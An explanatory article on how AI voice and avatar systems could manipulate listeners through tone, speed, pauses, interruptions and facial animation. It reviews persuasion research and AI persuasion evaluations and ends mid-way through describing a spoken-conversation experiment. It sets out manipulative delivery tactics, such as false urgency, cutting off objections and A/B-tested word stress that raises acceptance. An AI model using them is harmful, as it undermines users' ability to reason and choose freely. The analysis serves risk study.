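# Manipulation by AI systems through voice and visual cues

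## Manipulation, persuasion and how an AI system speaks

AI systems can now hold spoken conversations, appear as animated faces and make pictures, so they can influence people through delivery as well as wording. Some of that influence is harmless, but some may be manipulation, meaning influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. For example, an assistant can type the sentence "You should move your savings out of that account today" on a screen. It can also say the sentence quickly and at a raised pitch, stressing "today", or deliver it through an avatar (an animated face or body through which an AI system appears to speak) with a furrowed brow and its eyes fixed on the listener.

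All three encounters produce the same ten-word transcript. The transcript leaves out prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, speed, rhythm and pauses of speech, as opposed to its words. It also leaves out the face and any gap the voice left for the listener to ask why. The form in which a message arrives (text, speech, still image, video or animated face) is called its modality.

### Forms of influence

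In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) give definitions that also apply to voices and faces with little change. The group, most of whom worked at Google, limited their analysis to text, but they noted signs of risk in voice and realistic synthetic images and expected parts of their scheme to extend to them.

In that scheme persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does, so long as the person could in theory resist it. Persuasion covers both honest argument and manipulation, and a great deal of real talk mixes the two. Coercion falls outside it, because coercion narrows the person's choices by force or threat. So does exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. Applied to the savings example, the main terms come out like this:

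| Term | How it works | The savings example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence | The assistant explains that the balance exceeds the insured limit and suggests checking this with the bank |
| Manipulation | Exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways that degrade the person's decision-making | The assistant sounds frightened and hurries, so that the listener acts before asking why |
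| Deception (a special case of manipulation) | Causes a false belief | The assistant announces that the bank has failed, when it has not |
| Coercion | Restricts the choice itself | The assistant threatens to lock the account unless the listener obeys |

Philosophers often define manipulation as intentional and hidden. El-Sayed and colleagues quote one such definition, but their own working definition requires neither condition. It counts an output as manipulative if it is likely to change someone's mind by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in a way that damages their decision-making. This definition can be applied to a language model without settling what the model intends. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same scheme but puts the word "deliberately" back. Its measurements don't depend on that word, because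 the study counts manipulative cues in the model's output and records how people change afterwards.

El-Sayed and colleagues also borrow a distinction from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby that applies well to voices. Influence can bypass reason by operating outside a person's awareness, as a slightly warmer voice might. It can also counter reason by stirring an emotion that the person is aware of but that pulls against their judgement, as when a listener knows a voice is pleading and gives in anyway.

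Manipulation can harm a person through its process or its outcome. Akbulut and colleagues hold that the process is always harmful, regardless of the outcome, because it fails to respect the person's capacity to deliberate. Harm in the outcome depends on whether the attempt worked and whether the resulting belief or action was bad for the person. Either kind of harm can occur without the other. Using a frightening voice to get someone to take needed medicine causes process harm but perhaps no outcome harm. Honest argument can also lead to a bad outcome, as in an example from El-Sayed and colleagues where someone accepts good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

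### When an expressive voice becomes manipulation

All speech has a tone, and a listener may hear even a flat reading as calm, bored or cold. So emotion in a voice doesn't by itself make speech manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues make the same point about emotion in general, saying that good deliberation takes relevant emotional information into account. An urgent voice warning of smoke in the corridor accurately conveys how fast the listener should move. A slow, low voice may help a panicking caller reason better about a bill.

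The same urgent tone is misleading when an offer has no deadline. It falsely implies that time is short, and it discourages the pause in which the listener might find this out. The definitions raise two questions: whether the tone conveys something accurate and relevant, in proportion to the matter, and whether it leaves the listener able to stop and check. Akbulut and colleagues describe rational persuasion as changing a person's mind only if the evidence survives that person's own scrutiny, so a delivery that works only while the listener has no time for scrutiny is not rational persuasion.

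One could add a third question, whether the influence would still work if the listener knew about it. For example, would the advice still look good if the listener learned that a developer had set the voice to sound worried? This test catches many cases but misses some. The philosopher Michael Klenk has argued that manipulation need not be covert, and the pleading voice is a fair example.

Voice also makes it easier to mix manipulation with rational persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session. In text, the coach would have to put the shaming into words that a reader could identify, but in speech the coach can convey it by reciting the health benefits in a tone of contempt. Anyone who judged only the transcript would classify this as rational persuasion.

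### Two accounts of why delivery works

Psychologists have two well-established accounts of persuasion that bear on voices and faces, and they pull in different directions.

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model in the early 1980s. "Elaboration" means how much a person thinks about the content of a message. People who are motivated and able to think about a message weigh its arguments, which the model calls the central route. People who lack the motivation or the ability rely more on cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise or confidence, which the model calls the peripheral route. In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman presented students with a case for a compulsory final-year examination. Some students believed the examination might be introduced the next year and apply to them, while others believed it was a decade away. The first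 group responded mostly to the quality of the arguments, and the second mostly to the expertise of the source.

A voice can affect this process at two points. It can serve as a cue when a listener who isn't following the argument reasons that someone who sounds so sure must know. It can also change how much the listener thinks, because speech moves at the speaker's pace. The listener can't reread a doubtful claim and has to interrupt to get time to consider it.

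Relying on cues is reasonable, and a system can supply a cue without exploiting it. Confidence is a useful signal in people to the extent that it tracks knowledge, and many speakers hesitate involuntarily when they are unsure. A synthetic voice has no such link unless someone builds it in. Standard text-to-speech software will read a guess and a well-supported fact in the same assured tone. Listeners who judge knowledge by tone, as they do with people, will then make mistakes, even if no developer intended this. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation does not require intention, so under it a system like this could come close to manipulation by accident.

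Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model in marketing research in 1994. They argued that people learn over a lifetime how salespeople, advertisers and others try to influence them. Once people recognise a tactic, they interpret it differently, so a friendly question about their children comes across as a technique. They often discount the message or resist it, though they sometimes go along with a tactic that seems fair. To recognise a tactic, a listener has to notice the cue, connect it with a motive and have attention to spare. A barely noticeable tone should therefore meet less resistance than an overacted one.

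The model's prediction for a machine is unclear. A listener who knows that the voice is synthetic might dismiss its worried tone as a programmed setting. Another might be less wary because they think software earns no commission. Most adults have decades of experience with human salespeople but very little with synthetic voices whose tone a company has configured.

Together, the two accounts give no reason to expect that more expression will always be more persuasive. An urgent voice might sway inattentive listeners but put off suspicious ones, and an experiment that averaged over both groups could find almost no effect.

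### Measuring a persuasive effect

Researchers usually ask people to rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with a statement, expose them to a message, and ask again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion or behaviour between people who received the message and a control group.

In an invented example, 300 people rate the statement "The city should close its centre to cars", and the average is 48. Experimenters then split them at random into three groups of 100. The first group hears an argument for closure in an urgent synthetic voice, and its average rises to 57. The second hears the same argument in a flat voice and ends at 55. The third hears nothing about cars and ends at 51, perhaps because answering the question once made people think about it.

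The urgent recording has a persuasive effect of 57 − 51 = 6 points. The 9-point rise within that group overstates the effect, since people moved 3 points without any message. The urgent tone itself accounts for only 57 − 55 = 2 points, which can be calculated only because another group heard the flat voice. A matched-words experiment like this one keeps the wording fixed and varies only the voice, face or other delivery. Recordings suit it better than live conversation, because in a live exchange a change of tone alters the listener's replies, and soon the words differ too.

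A 2-point effect of tone is hard to detect. Suppose that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25, which is plausible on such a scale. With 100 people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between them is 25 × √(2/100), or about 3.5 points. The 6-point effect then has a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 13, which includes zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point effect at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenters would need about 2,450 people per group. They would need fewer if they used each person's first rating to predict the second. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, the relevant standard deviation falls from 25 to 15, and the required sample falls to about 880 per group. A small study that reports no effect of tone may therefore have had too few participants to detect one.

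The meaning of the number depends on the control group. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control participants information cards slanted towards one side of the question, while the other participants chatted with a model that argued for one side. Their measure is therefore the effect the model adds beyond that of reading slanted material. In the invented example, the control group heard no argument, so the 6 points include the argument's whole effect. Comparing two such figures directly would be misleading.

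Researchers also can't tell from a shift in opinion alone what caused it. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because people may have moved in response to manipulative cues, good arguments or both. Efficacy is how far people change after talking to a model, and propensity is how often the model uses manipulative techniques. In their experiments, which took place in text, high propensity did not reliably go with high efficacy. The distinction matters for voices because an experimenter who makes a recording sound urgent and finds that listeners comply has shown that urgency persuades. To show that an AI system manipulates by voice, researchers would have to find the system using such a tone in circumstances where it misleads.

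### What happens to tone inside a voice system

Whether an AI system can produce a tone of that kind, or respond to the listener's tone, depends on its design. Three designs are in use. Suppose a user says "I'm fine" to each in a shaking voice.

A cascaded voice system chains separate models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the original ChatGPT Voice this way. A speech-to-text model first transcribes the user's words. If the user says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice, the transcript contains only the words, unless the transcriber adds a label for the tremor. A large language model then writes a reply, and a text-to-speech model reads it aloud. The text-to-speech model chooses a pitch and pace for each sentence based on the wording, the punctuation and any style the operator has set, without access to how the user sounded. OpenAI acknowledges that information could be lost between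 the models, and *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) lists timing and conversational rhythm among the possible losses.

A cascaded system therefore can't detect a user's mood from their tone of voice. This limits one route to manipulation, because the system can't exploit fear that only the voice reveals, though it can still detect fear in the user's words. Its speech output isn't limited in the same way, and an operator can give it an urgent or tender voice for every caller.

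A speech-to-speech model is a single model that takes in sound and produces sound. Such models typically convert audio into a rapid stream of small numerical units that preserve something of how the words sounded, then predict the units of a reply, which a decoder turns into audio. A tremor in the user's voice can therefore reach the part of the system that composes the answer, though the model may not use it. The model generates the words and tone of its reply together, from patterns it learned in training.

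ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode worked like this, but in turns. It waited for the user to stop speaking, which it judged by silence. Pauses are part of prosody and can mean different things, but the system treated them only as the end of a turn, so someone who hesitated over a hard question could lose theirs. OpenAI reports that background noise could also trigger an interruption.

A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time, as people do on a telephone call. It can still pick up the listener's tone, and it can now also choose its timing in the conversation. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, lists the actions that OpenAI's current model selects from many times a second: talk, listen, wait, interrupt, trigger a tool, or make a small sound such as "hmm" or "yeah" to signal attention.

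These are ordinary conversational behaviors, and each can be used to persuade. A well-placed "mhmm" can make a speaker feel understood. Interrupting can cut off an objection. Silence after a claim gives the listener time to weigh it, so in terms of the elaboration likelihood model, a system that controls silence has some control over how much the listener thinks about the claim. The design permits these uses, but the only relevant figure OpenAI gives is from early evaluations by the language-teaching company Speak, which found that GPT-Live-1 gave learners more time to think, with almost 80% fewer interruptions than earlier turn-based systems.

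### GPT-Live

GPT-Live, a family of full-duplex voice models, has powered ChatGPT's voice feature since 8 July 2026. It was released in a larger version for paying users and a "mini" version for everyone else, and OpenAI opened the larger one to outside developers on 10 September. OpenAI says more than 150 million people use features such as Voice and Dictation each week, including people who only dictate and never hear a reply. In matched conversations of five to ten minutes, human raters preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time, according to The Batch. This result measures how pleasant the conversations were and doesn't show whether anyone came to believe something new.

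Full-duplex models existed before GPT-Live. The French laboratory Kyutai released one called Moshi in 2024, and in January 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia released PersonaPlex, which builds on Moshi and has weights that anyone can download. A company can add safeguards to its own service, but it has far less control over a model that runs on someone else's computer.

GPT-Live doesn't fit neatly into any of the three designs, because it works partly like the older cascade when a task needs a web search or difficult reasoning. The voice model passes the task to a separate model in the background, keeps the conversation going, and works the result into its speech when it arrives. Developers can choose the background model, including one from another company. OpenAI describes its own candidates as text models, and its *Changelog* lists text and images as the inputs of two of them, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6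 Luna. These models would therefore receive no sign that a user's voice was shaking unless the voice model or the developer's software described it in words.

The substance of an answer and its delivery can therefore have different sources. A careful, balanced answer from the background model could reach the listener in an insistent tone. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the company's safety document for the release, states that delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it. This applies to the substance of the answer, while the delivery depends on the voice model and on whoever configures it.

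Several parties can configure how an AI system speaks. In ChatGPT, OpenAI supplies nine preset voices, and a user can ask the assistant to slow down. Developers who build on GPT-Live can set tone, pace and conversational style in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Since 16 October they have also been able to create a new voice by describing it in a sentence. Since 15 October their software has been able to act on a user's words while the user is still speaking, and since 2 November any organisation with access has been able to have GPT-Live place phone calls. Each of these features has ordinary commercial uses, such as confirming a restaurant booking. Together they let an OpenAI customer decide how a voice sounds, how it handles interruptions and whom it calls.

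OpenAI reports that ChatGPT has safeguards against voice cloning, the use of a synthetic voice to imitate a real person. Its testers also checked the models for scams, manipulation and emotional reliance, which is dependence on an AI system for emotional support to a degree that harms the user or displaces other people.

The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times), in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026), reported that a newer version, GPT-Live-1.1, has run in the voice service for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers since 15 October and became available to developers on 19 November. It improves pronunciation and speech recognition across languages, and it keeps its accent and voice steadier when it switches between them. The basic design is the same. It takes in and produces text and audio, and another model has to handle any pictures. GPT-Live-1.1 therefore cannot see the user's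 face directly and has no face of its own to show.

### How speech drives a face

Other software animates the face, usually once the speech is ready. The program cuts the audio into slices of a few hundredths of a second and predicts a mouth shape for each, such as closed lips for "p", "b" and "m" or rounded lips for "oo". It then uses these predictions to move control points on a three-dimensional head, or to guide an image generator that redraws a photograph frame by frame.

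Speech sounds largely determine how an avatar's mouth moves, but they provide much less information about the brows, gaze, blinking or tilt of the head, so the software has to fill these in. It may draw on patterns from videos of people talking, in which case a loud, high voice tends to produce a more agitated face. Or it may follow a separate emotion setting, which lets an operator put a worried face on a calm voice. In a cascaded system that ends with an avatar, a language model can write ten neutral words of savings advice, a speech model can add urgency, and an animation model can add a frown. A check on the language model alone would miss both the urgency and the frown.

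The starting photograph can show anybody. If it shows a real person and the finished video has them giving advice they never gave, the video is a deepfake, meaning synthetic or altered video, images or audio that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not.

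## How tone of voice affects belief and compliance

A company that deploys a voice system can choose its pitch, pace, loudness and pauses, but these choices matter for manipulation only if they change what listeners believe or do. Most explanations of how this might happen involve two steps. Listeners first infer something about the speaker from the sound of the voice, such as that she is sure of her facts or that she is kind. This inference then makes them more willing to believe the message or go along with a request. Either step can fail. For example, a faster voice may sound more confident to everyone who hears it without changing their opinions.

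Speakers rarely change one vocal feature at a time, which makes it hard to test how each feature affects belief and compliance. An actor who tries to speak faster, for example, may also get louder. Some researchers therefore edit recordings so that only one feature changes. Others let speakers perform as they like and then measure the features of their speech. Editing isolates the effect of one feature, but the edited voice may not resemble how a real persuader would speak.

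### Speakers who try to persuade

In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) let speakers choose how to sound persuasive. They asked 24 people to read the same positive review of a smart TV aloud twice, once as they normally would and once in a way that might persuade a listener to buy it. Speakers could win a $50 gift card if their persuasion worked. Online workers then each heard one recording and rated the TV from 1 to 7. Later experiments used more speakers and a different product, a short task in which people guess emotions from photographs of faces.

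| What listeners heard | Listeners | After a normal reading | After a persuasive reading | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scripted TV review | 713 | 5.01 | 5.17 | d = 0.15 |
| A scripted TV review, with some speakers announcing that they wanted to convince | 1,104 | 4.78 | 4.98 | d = 0.18 |
| The speaker's own review of the task | 1,086 | 4.51 | 4.86 | d = 0.28 |
| The speaker's own review, from two selected speakers | 1,313 | 76% chose the task | 81% chose the task | odds ratio 1.40 |

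Here d is a difference measured in standard deviations, and these differences are small. If we picked one listener at random from each group, at d = 0.15 the one who heard the persuasive reading would like the TV more about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if tone made no difference. At d = 0.28 the figure is about 58%. In the experiment where listeners chose between two tasks, the persuasive voice changed the choice of roughly one extra person in twenty.

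Two kinds of warning made people like the TV less, but neither measurably weakened the effect of tone. In the first experiment, half the listeners saw a notice that the manufacturer had paid the reviewer. In the second, some speakers said outright that they wanted to convince the listener to buy the TV. These results are only weak evidence that warnings don't work against tone, because the effect is so small that an experiment on 713 people would usually miss the difference even if the notice had cancelled the effect completely.

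The third experiment gives better evidence. Van Zant and Berger asked listeners how much they agreed that the speaker was obviously trying to persuade them, and the average rating rose from 4.18 to 4.56 on a 7-point scale when the speaker used a persuasive voice. Listeners therefore noticed the attempt, on average, but the voice still persuaded them. Speakers gained nothing from trying to write a persuasive review. Under the persuasion knowledge model, people should resist a tactic once they recognise it, but a confident tone may be hard to hold against a speaker because it is difficult to say when a voice sounds surer than it should.

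Van Zant and Berger conclude that a persuasive voice makes speakers seem more confident without making them seem less sincere, and that listeners take the confidence as a sign that the speaker really likes the product. That inference was wrong in the TV experiments, because the speakers were reading the researchers' script and their extra confidence came from an instruction and the chance of a gift card. Listeners could draw much the same wrong conclusion from a synthetic voice that reads a sales script confidently.

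### Loudness and pitch

Speech-analysis software showed that when the speakers tried to persuade, they spoke louder, varied their loudness more, raised their pitch and talked faster. Only the two loudness measures were associated with more favourable opinions among listeners. Van Zant and Berger then recorded 44 new speakers with clip-on microphones, so that leaning towards the computer would not be measured as speaking louder. The changes in loudness and pitch appeared again, but the increase in speed did not.

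Average loudness rose by only one decibel, from 70.9 to 71.9. That is close to the smallest difference people can hear between two sounds played one after the other, and each listener in the main experiments heard only one recording, on their own equipment and at a volume they had set themselves. The extra decibel is therefore unlikely to have persuaded anyone by itself. The louder readings probably differed in some other way too, such as having the brighter, tenser sound of a voice making an effort. Accounting for the loudness measures reduced the estimated influence of a persuasive reading on opinion only from 0.10 to 0.09 in standardised units, which left most of the effect unexplained.

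When people speak up, their voices get louder and the quality of the sound also changes. A developer who turns up the output of a speech synthesiser copies only the loudness. A speech-to-speech model trained on recordings of people might reproduce both.

The evidence on pitch is less consistent. The speakers who tried to persuade raised their pitch by nearly a semitone, with no detectable effect on opinion. In a 2012 experiment by Casey Klofstad, Rindy Anderson and Susan Peters, listeners chose between higher and lower versions of the same voice asking for their vote, and tended to prefer the lower one. But *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation* (Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which a higher pitch enhanced credibility. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because choosing a leader is a different judgement from deciding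 whether a claim is true, but they don't support a general claim that a deeper voice persuades.

### Speed

In 1976, Norman Miller and three colleagues published the best-known study of speaking speed. In two field experiments, they played people recordings of the same message at different speeds. Listeners rated fast speakers, at about 190 words a minute, as more knowledgeable and objective than slow ones, at about 110, and the fast speakers changed more listeners' minds. Miller's group concluded that fast speech acts as a general sign of credibility.

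Later studies variously found the same advantage for fast speech, no advantage, or a disadvantage. One explanation is that fast speech leaves listeners less time to think. Smith and Shaffer (1995), in *Speed of Speech and Persuasion*, compared strong and weak arguments spoken at 180 and 220 words a minute, and found that the quality of the arguments made less difference at the faster speed. In terms of the elaboration likelihood model, listeners were thinking less about whether the arguments were good.

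Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages*, tested a wider range of speeds. They recorded a woman arguing that students should get lower tuition fees in return for part-time work at their university, and altered her speed digitally without changing her pitch or intonation. One version of the talk gave strong reasons, such as smaller classes and support from student groups. The other gave weak ones, such as a better-looking campus. A listener who is thinking carefully should respond much better to the strong version, so the gap between the two shows how much thinking took place. The first experiment, on 332 Canadian students, produced these results:

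| Words a minute | How confident the speaker sounded (1 to 7) | Share of variation in opinion linked to argument strength (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|
| 113 | 2.95 | 3% |
| 148 | 4.70 | 15% |
| 192 | 5.89 | 10% |
| 197 | 5.39 | 6% |

Perceived confidence doubled between the slowest voice and the second fastest. Because only the speed changed, this is good evidence that speaking speed affects how confident a speaker seems. The drop in perceived confidence at the fastest speed is less convincing. A half-point drop is odd for only five extra words a minute, and could be due to chance or some quirk of the editing.

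Guyer and colleagues pooled six experiments with 3,958 participants and speeds of up to 218 words a minute, and again found that confidence rose with speed and then levelled off or fell. Careful thinking followed a similar curve, though the statistical evidence was modest when they measured it by the difference in effect between strong and weak arguments (p = 0.031). Beyond the speaker's natural pace of 174 words a minute, listeners reported that the message was harder to follow, and this difficulty statistically accounted for the change in how much the strength of the arguments mattered.

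So speed can influence belief even when listeners infer nothing about the speaker. It changes how well people can examine what they hear, which can help a speaker with a bad argument more than one with a good argument. The size of this benefit is uncertain. In the first experiment, very fast speech reduced the advantage of strong arguments but did not reliably make weak ones more convincing. Overall opinion was about one point higher on a 7-point scale with the fastest voice than with the slowest. In a second experiment, on 307 students in Spain, the difference was about a third of a point and could have been due to chance.

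Fast talkers can also seem less kind and less dependable, as some of the older studies that Guyer and colleagues review found. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Speaking Slower Influences Consumer Behavior* describes research by Jonah Berger and Giovanni Luca Cascio Rizzo in which people who spoke a little more slowly seemed more empathetic and were better liked. A voice designed to sell insurance in a two-minute call would therefore probably need a different speed from one designed to get people to confide in it, and a safety test that checked only for rushed speech would miss the slower voice.

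### Pauses

In persuasion research, frequent pauses in speeches and recorded statements have made speakers seem less competent and less persuasive. *The Power of Pausing*, an undated manuscript on customer service, argues that pauses have a different effect in conversation because the other person can speak during them.

The evidence comes partly from 189 telephone calls to a large American retailer. Software counted every silence of at least 0.3 seconds within an employee's turn, and customers rated how helpful the employee had been. Employees who paused more often got better ratings. Their customers also said "yeah" or "okay" more often, which statistically accounted for part of the higher ratings. The link between pauses and ratings was borderline (p = 0.053) and became clear only after adjustment for many other features of the call. A causal effect is more plausible because an experiment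 in the same manuscript, in which a trained partner paused more or less often during a joint problem-solving task, had similar results.

Researchers have proposed that a pause invites the listener to agree, and that agreeing aloud makes the listener feel more positively about the speaker, even though the "okay" may have meant only "I heard you". A full-duplex voice model can leave such pauses and keep talking through the replies. But this research measured satisfaction and liking, not whether well-placed pauses also get people to accept a doubtful claim. In Van Zant and Berger's recordings, which were monologues, the number of pauses had no detectable effect on opinion.

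### From impression to belief

Hearing a speaker's voice changes people's impressions most when they disagree with the speaker. In *The Humanizing Voice*, Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017) filmed six people explaining their views on abortion, the war in Afghanistan, or country and rap music. Other people watched the film, heard the soundtrack or read a transcript, then rated the speaker on traits such as being rational, refined and adult. The scale ran from −3 to 3, with 0 as the average person. Among those who disagreed with the speaker or were neutral, the average rating was 0.06 after reading and 0.63 after listening (d = 0.55). Adding the picture made no significant further difference.

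A second experiment featured eight supporters of candidates in the 2016 American presidential primaries. It included statements the supporters had written, to check that the first result did not arise only because transcribed speech reads badly. Opponents again seemed more thoughtful when people heard them (0.71) than when people read their words (0.19), and the pattern recurred just before the general election. The results were less consistent when people already agreed with the speaker.

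This effect could be good, because someone who hears an opponent as a thinking person may consider the argument more fairly, without bypassing reason. It becomes a concern when the voice that sounds thoughtful comes from a script or from a machine that has done no comparable thinking.

Schroeder and colleagues also found that people who disagreed with the speaker rated themselves as more persuaded after listening than after reading (2.49 versus 2.10 on a scale from 0 to 6). They rightly call this result preliminary. People estimated how much their beliefs had changed instead of stating them before and after. Two of the four questions in the persuasion score also asked how rational the speaker's beliefs were and how hard the speaker had thought about them. Those questions measure people's impression of the speaker again, so it is not surprising that this impression predicted the score.

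The evidence that confidence persuades has the same weakness. In Van Zant and Berger's first experiment, the effect of tone on opinion almost vanished once the analysis accounted for how confident the speaker seemed. This could mean that the speaker's apparent confidence changed listeners' opinions. But listeners judged the TV and the speaker in the same sitting, so liking the TV might well have led them to remember its reviewer as more confident. The analysis can't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, researchers would have to vary how confident a speaker seems while keeping the voice the same, then check whether opinions change.

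Experiments show directly that delivery changes listeners' impressions of a speaker, sometimes by a lot, and that it changes their opinions and choices, usually by a little. The changes in impression plausibly cause the changes in opinion, but this is much less certain, and speaking speed appears to affect opinions partly in some other way.

### Synthetic voices

Synthetic speech suits this research because software can alter a single word and leave the rest unchanged. The system that Leschanowsky and colleagues used first converts text into a string of speech sounds and predicts how long each should last. In "bat", for example, it might give the "b" two short slices of time, the vowel four and the "t" one. Multiplying those numbers stretches the word, which tends to make it sound emphasised. Another network then turns the result into audio.

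Leschanowsky and colleagues tested how people respond to requests for personal data. In their first study, 343 people in Britain read or heard an imaginary app's requests to use their information. In the mildest version of a ride-hailing request, the app asked for a first name and a pick-up address, and promised to delete them afterwards. In the most intrusive version, it asked for credit card details, which the company could share worldwide and keep for ten years. Listeners could tell the mild requests from the intrusive ones, but people were less willing to accept a spoken request than a written one. The researchers suspect that this is because spoken terms are harder to take in.

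The second study, with 594 people, varied the speed of the words "Accept" and "Decline". The changes shifted decisions towards acceptance, even when the altered word was "Decline", which suggests that emphasis doesn't simply draw people towards a word. The researchers describe the effect as less controllable than they had predicted. It can happen without the listener forming any view of the speaker. A fraction of a second's difference in one word may affect attention, or how the choice feels, without the person noticing. A company could use the effect without understanding it, by trying several versions on its callers and keeping whichever one got the most people to say yes. Transcripts wouldn't show which version a caller heard, because the words would be the same.

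Stress can also make synthetic speech easier to follow. People normally stress what is new to the listener, but a synthesiser that reads each sentence in isolation may stress the wrong word. Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, had 212 people interact with an agent that recommended a camera. A voice that placed stress according to what the user already knew led to a better opinion of the brand than text did. The voice seemed more human and the advice more personal, and those two impressions statistically accounted for the difference. Because the text version had no voice at all, this comparison can't show how much the stress contributed.

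How human a speaker seems to listeners appears to depend on how the voice sounds. In a fourth experiment, Schroeder and colleagues compared people's real voices with computer-generated ones. Among listeners who disagreed with the message, the computer-generated voice scored 0.49 on traits related to thinking, between the real voice (0.66) and the transcript (0.28). On traits related to warmth, it scored below the transcript (−0.04 against 0.41). The Association for Psychological Science's *Hearing an Opinion Spoken Aloud Humanizes the Person Behind It* names intonation and pauses as likely reasons why speech makes people seem more human. Current systems handle both far better than the software of 2017 did, so their voices may no longer seem less warm than text.

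None of these experiments made a synthetic voice sound frightened, tender or urgent while keeping the words fixed, so they are only indirect evidence about the worried voice in the savings example. The effect may also be weaker for a machine. A confident human voice may persuade because it suggests that the speaker believes what she is saying, and a listener who remembers that the software has never watched the TV has less reason to infer such a belief.

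Listeners can apply gender stereotypes to AI voices. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, researchers at Brigham Young University had 4,300 people talk by telephone with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their minds on a political topic. All the agents used the same prompt, with a male-sounding or female-sounding voice assigned at random. The two kinds of voice were equally persuasive overall, but female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that clashed with stereotypes about women. Male-sounding voices had no such disadvantage.

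The agents composed their replies during the call, so the wording could differ along with the voice. The voice was still the only thing the researchers assigned differently, so any effect originated with it. Even with no overall difference between the voices, a campaign that knew which voice worked better on each topic could choose accordingly.

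## Whether an AI system persuades more by voice than by text

The most direct way to test whether an AI system persuades more by voice than by text is to have one model make the same case aloud to some people and in writing to others. Such experiments are scarce, and several of them concern shopping. Researchers who study political opinion have mostly compared an AI voice with a human voice, which shows whether the system persuades people as well as a person does, or with no conversation, which shows whether it changes minds at all. An AI voice could do well in both comparisons and still persuade less than the same model does in writing.

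### An AI voice against a human voice

In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI reports testing how well GPT-4o, the speech-to-speech model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, could change people's political preferences. The test included more than 3,800 people from American states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe. Participants either listened to a recorded clip or had a conversation, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a human. The AI clips moved participants' hypothetical party preferences 78% as far as the human clips did, and the AI conversations moved them 65% as far as the human conversations did.

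These percentages don't show whether GPT-4o was more persuasive in a monologue or in a conversation, because the 78% is relative to human clips and the 65% is relative to human conversations. If human conversations moved people 20% further than human clips, the AI clips and AI conversations had equal effects (0.78 ÷ 0.65 = 1.2). If the human difference was larger than that, GPT-4o's conversations were more persuasive than its clips. In text, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a typed exchange than in a single written message.

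When OpenAI surveyed the participants again a week later, it found effects of 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips, both close to zero. OpenAI played them clips supporting the opposite view only after this second survey, so those clips can't explain why the effect faded. The effects of the typed conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied lasted longer, with 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect still present after a month. This doesn't show that spoken persuasion fades faster, because party preference is probably more settled than an opinion about a particular policy, and people may drift back to their usual party however the message reached them.

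OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as low for voice and medium for text, using thresholds it had registered in advance. These ratings do not show that the model persuaded more in text, because the two studies measured different outcomes and set different standards. In the text study, GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were compared with articles by professional writers on selected political topics. They were not more persuasive overall, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons, which put the model marginally over the threshold for medium risk. In the voice study, GPT-4o had to match a human speaker. An AI conversation that was 65% as effective as a human one might still have changed more minds than a chatbot that narrowly beat a written article.

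Some outside testers recruited by OpenAI worried that false information would be more persuasive in GPT-4o's voice, especially if someone instructed the model to speak emotively or emphatically. OpenAI responded by citing the persuasion study. But it doesn't mention giving the model any such instruction in that study, so the low rating is weak evidence about how persuasive the voice would be if an operator made it urgent or pleading.

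### A spoken conversation against no conversation

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, ran a more detailed experiment on spoken persuasion. They asked 616 people in Britain to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far), and then randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers instructed the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough in one group and that it had gone too far in another, and gave it no position in the third. The fourth group, the control, recorded a short statement of their own views. This is a better control than silence because stating an opinion can itself change it.

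The researchers call the set-up full duplex because participants could interrupt the model, but it was closer to a cascaded voice system. The text version of GPT-4o wrote the replies and a separate speech model read them aloud, so the model that chose the arguments had no direct access to the participant's tone. The researchers did not instruct it to persuade anyone, only to keep to its assigned position if that position was tenable and to limit each reply to 125 tokens, or roughly 90 words.

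| | Assigned "not far enough" | No assigned position | Assigned "too far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion compared with control | −0.96 | −0.37 | +0.38 |
| Approximate 95% confidence interval | −1.27 to −0.65 | −0.64 to −0.10 | 0.14 to 0.62 |
| Conversations where the model introduced new evidence | 98% | 73% | 88% |
| Conversations where it engaged with the user's stated reasons | 85% | 74% | 52% |
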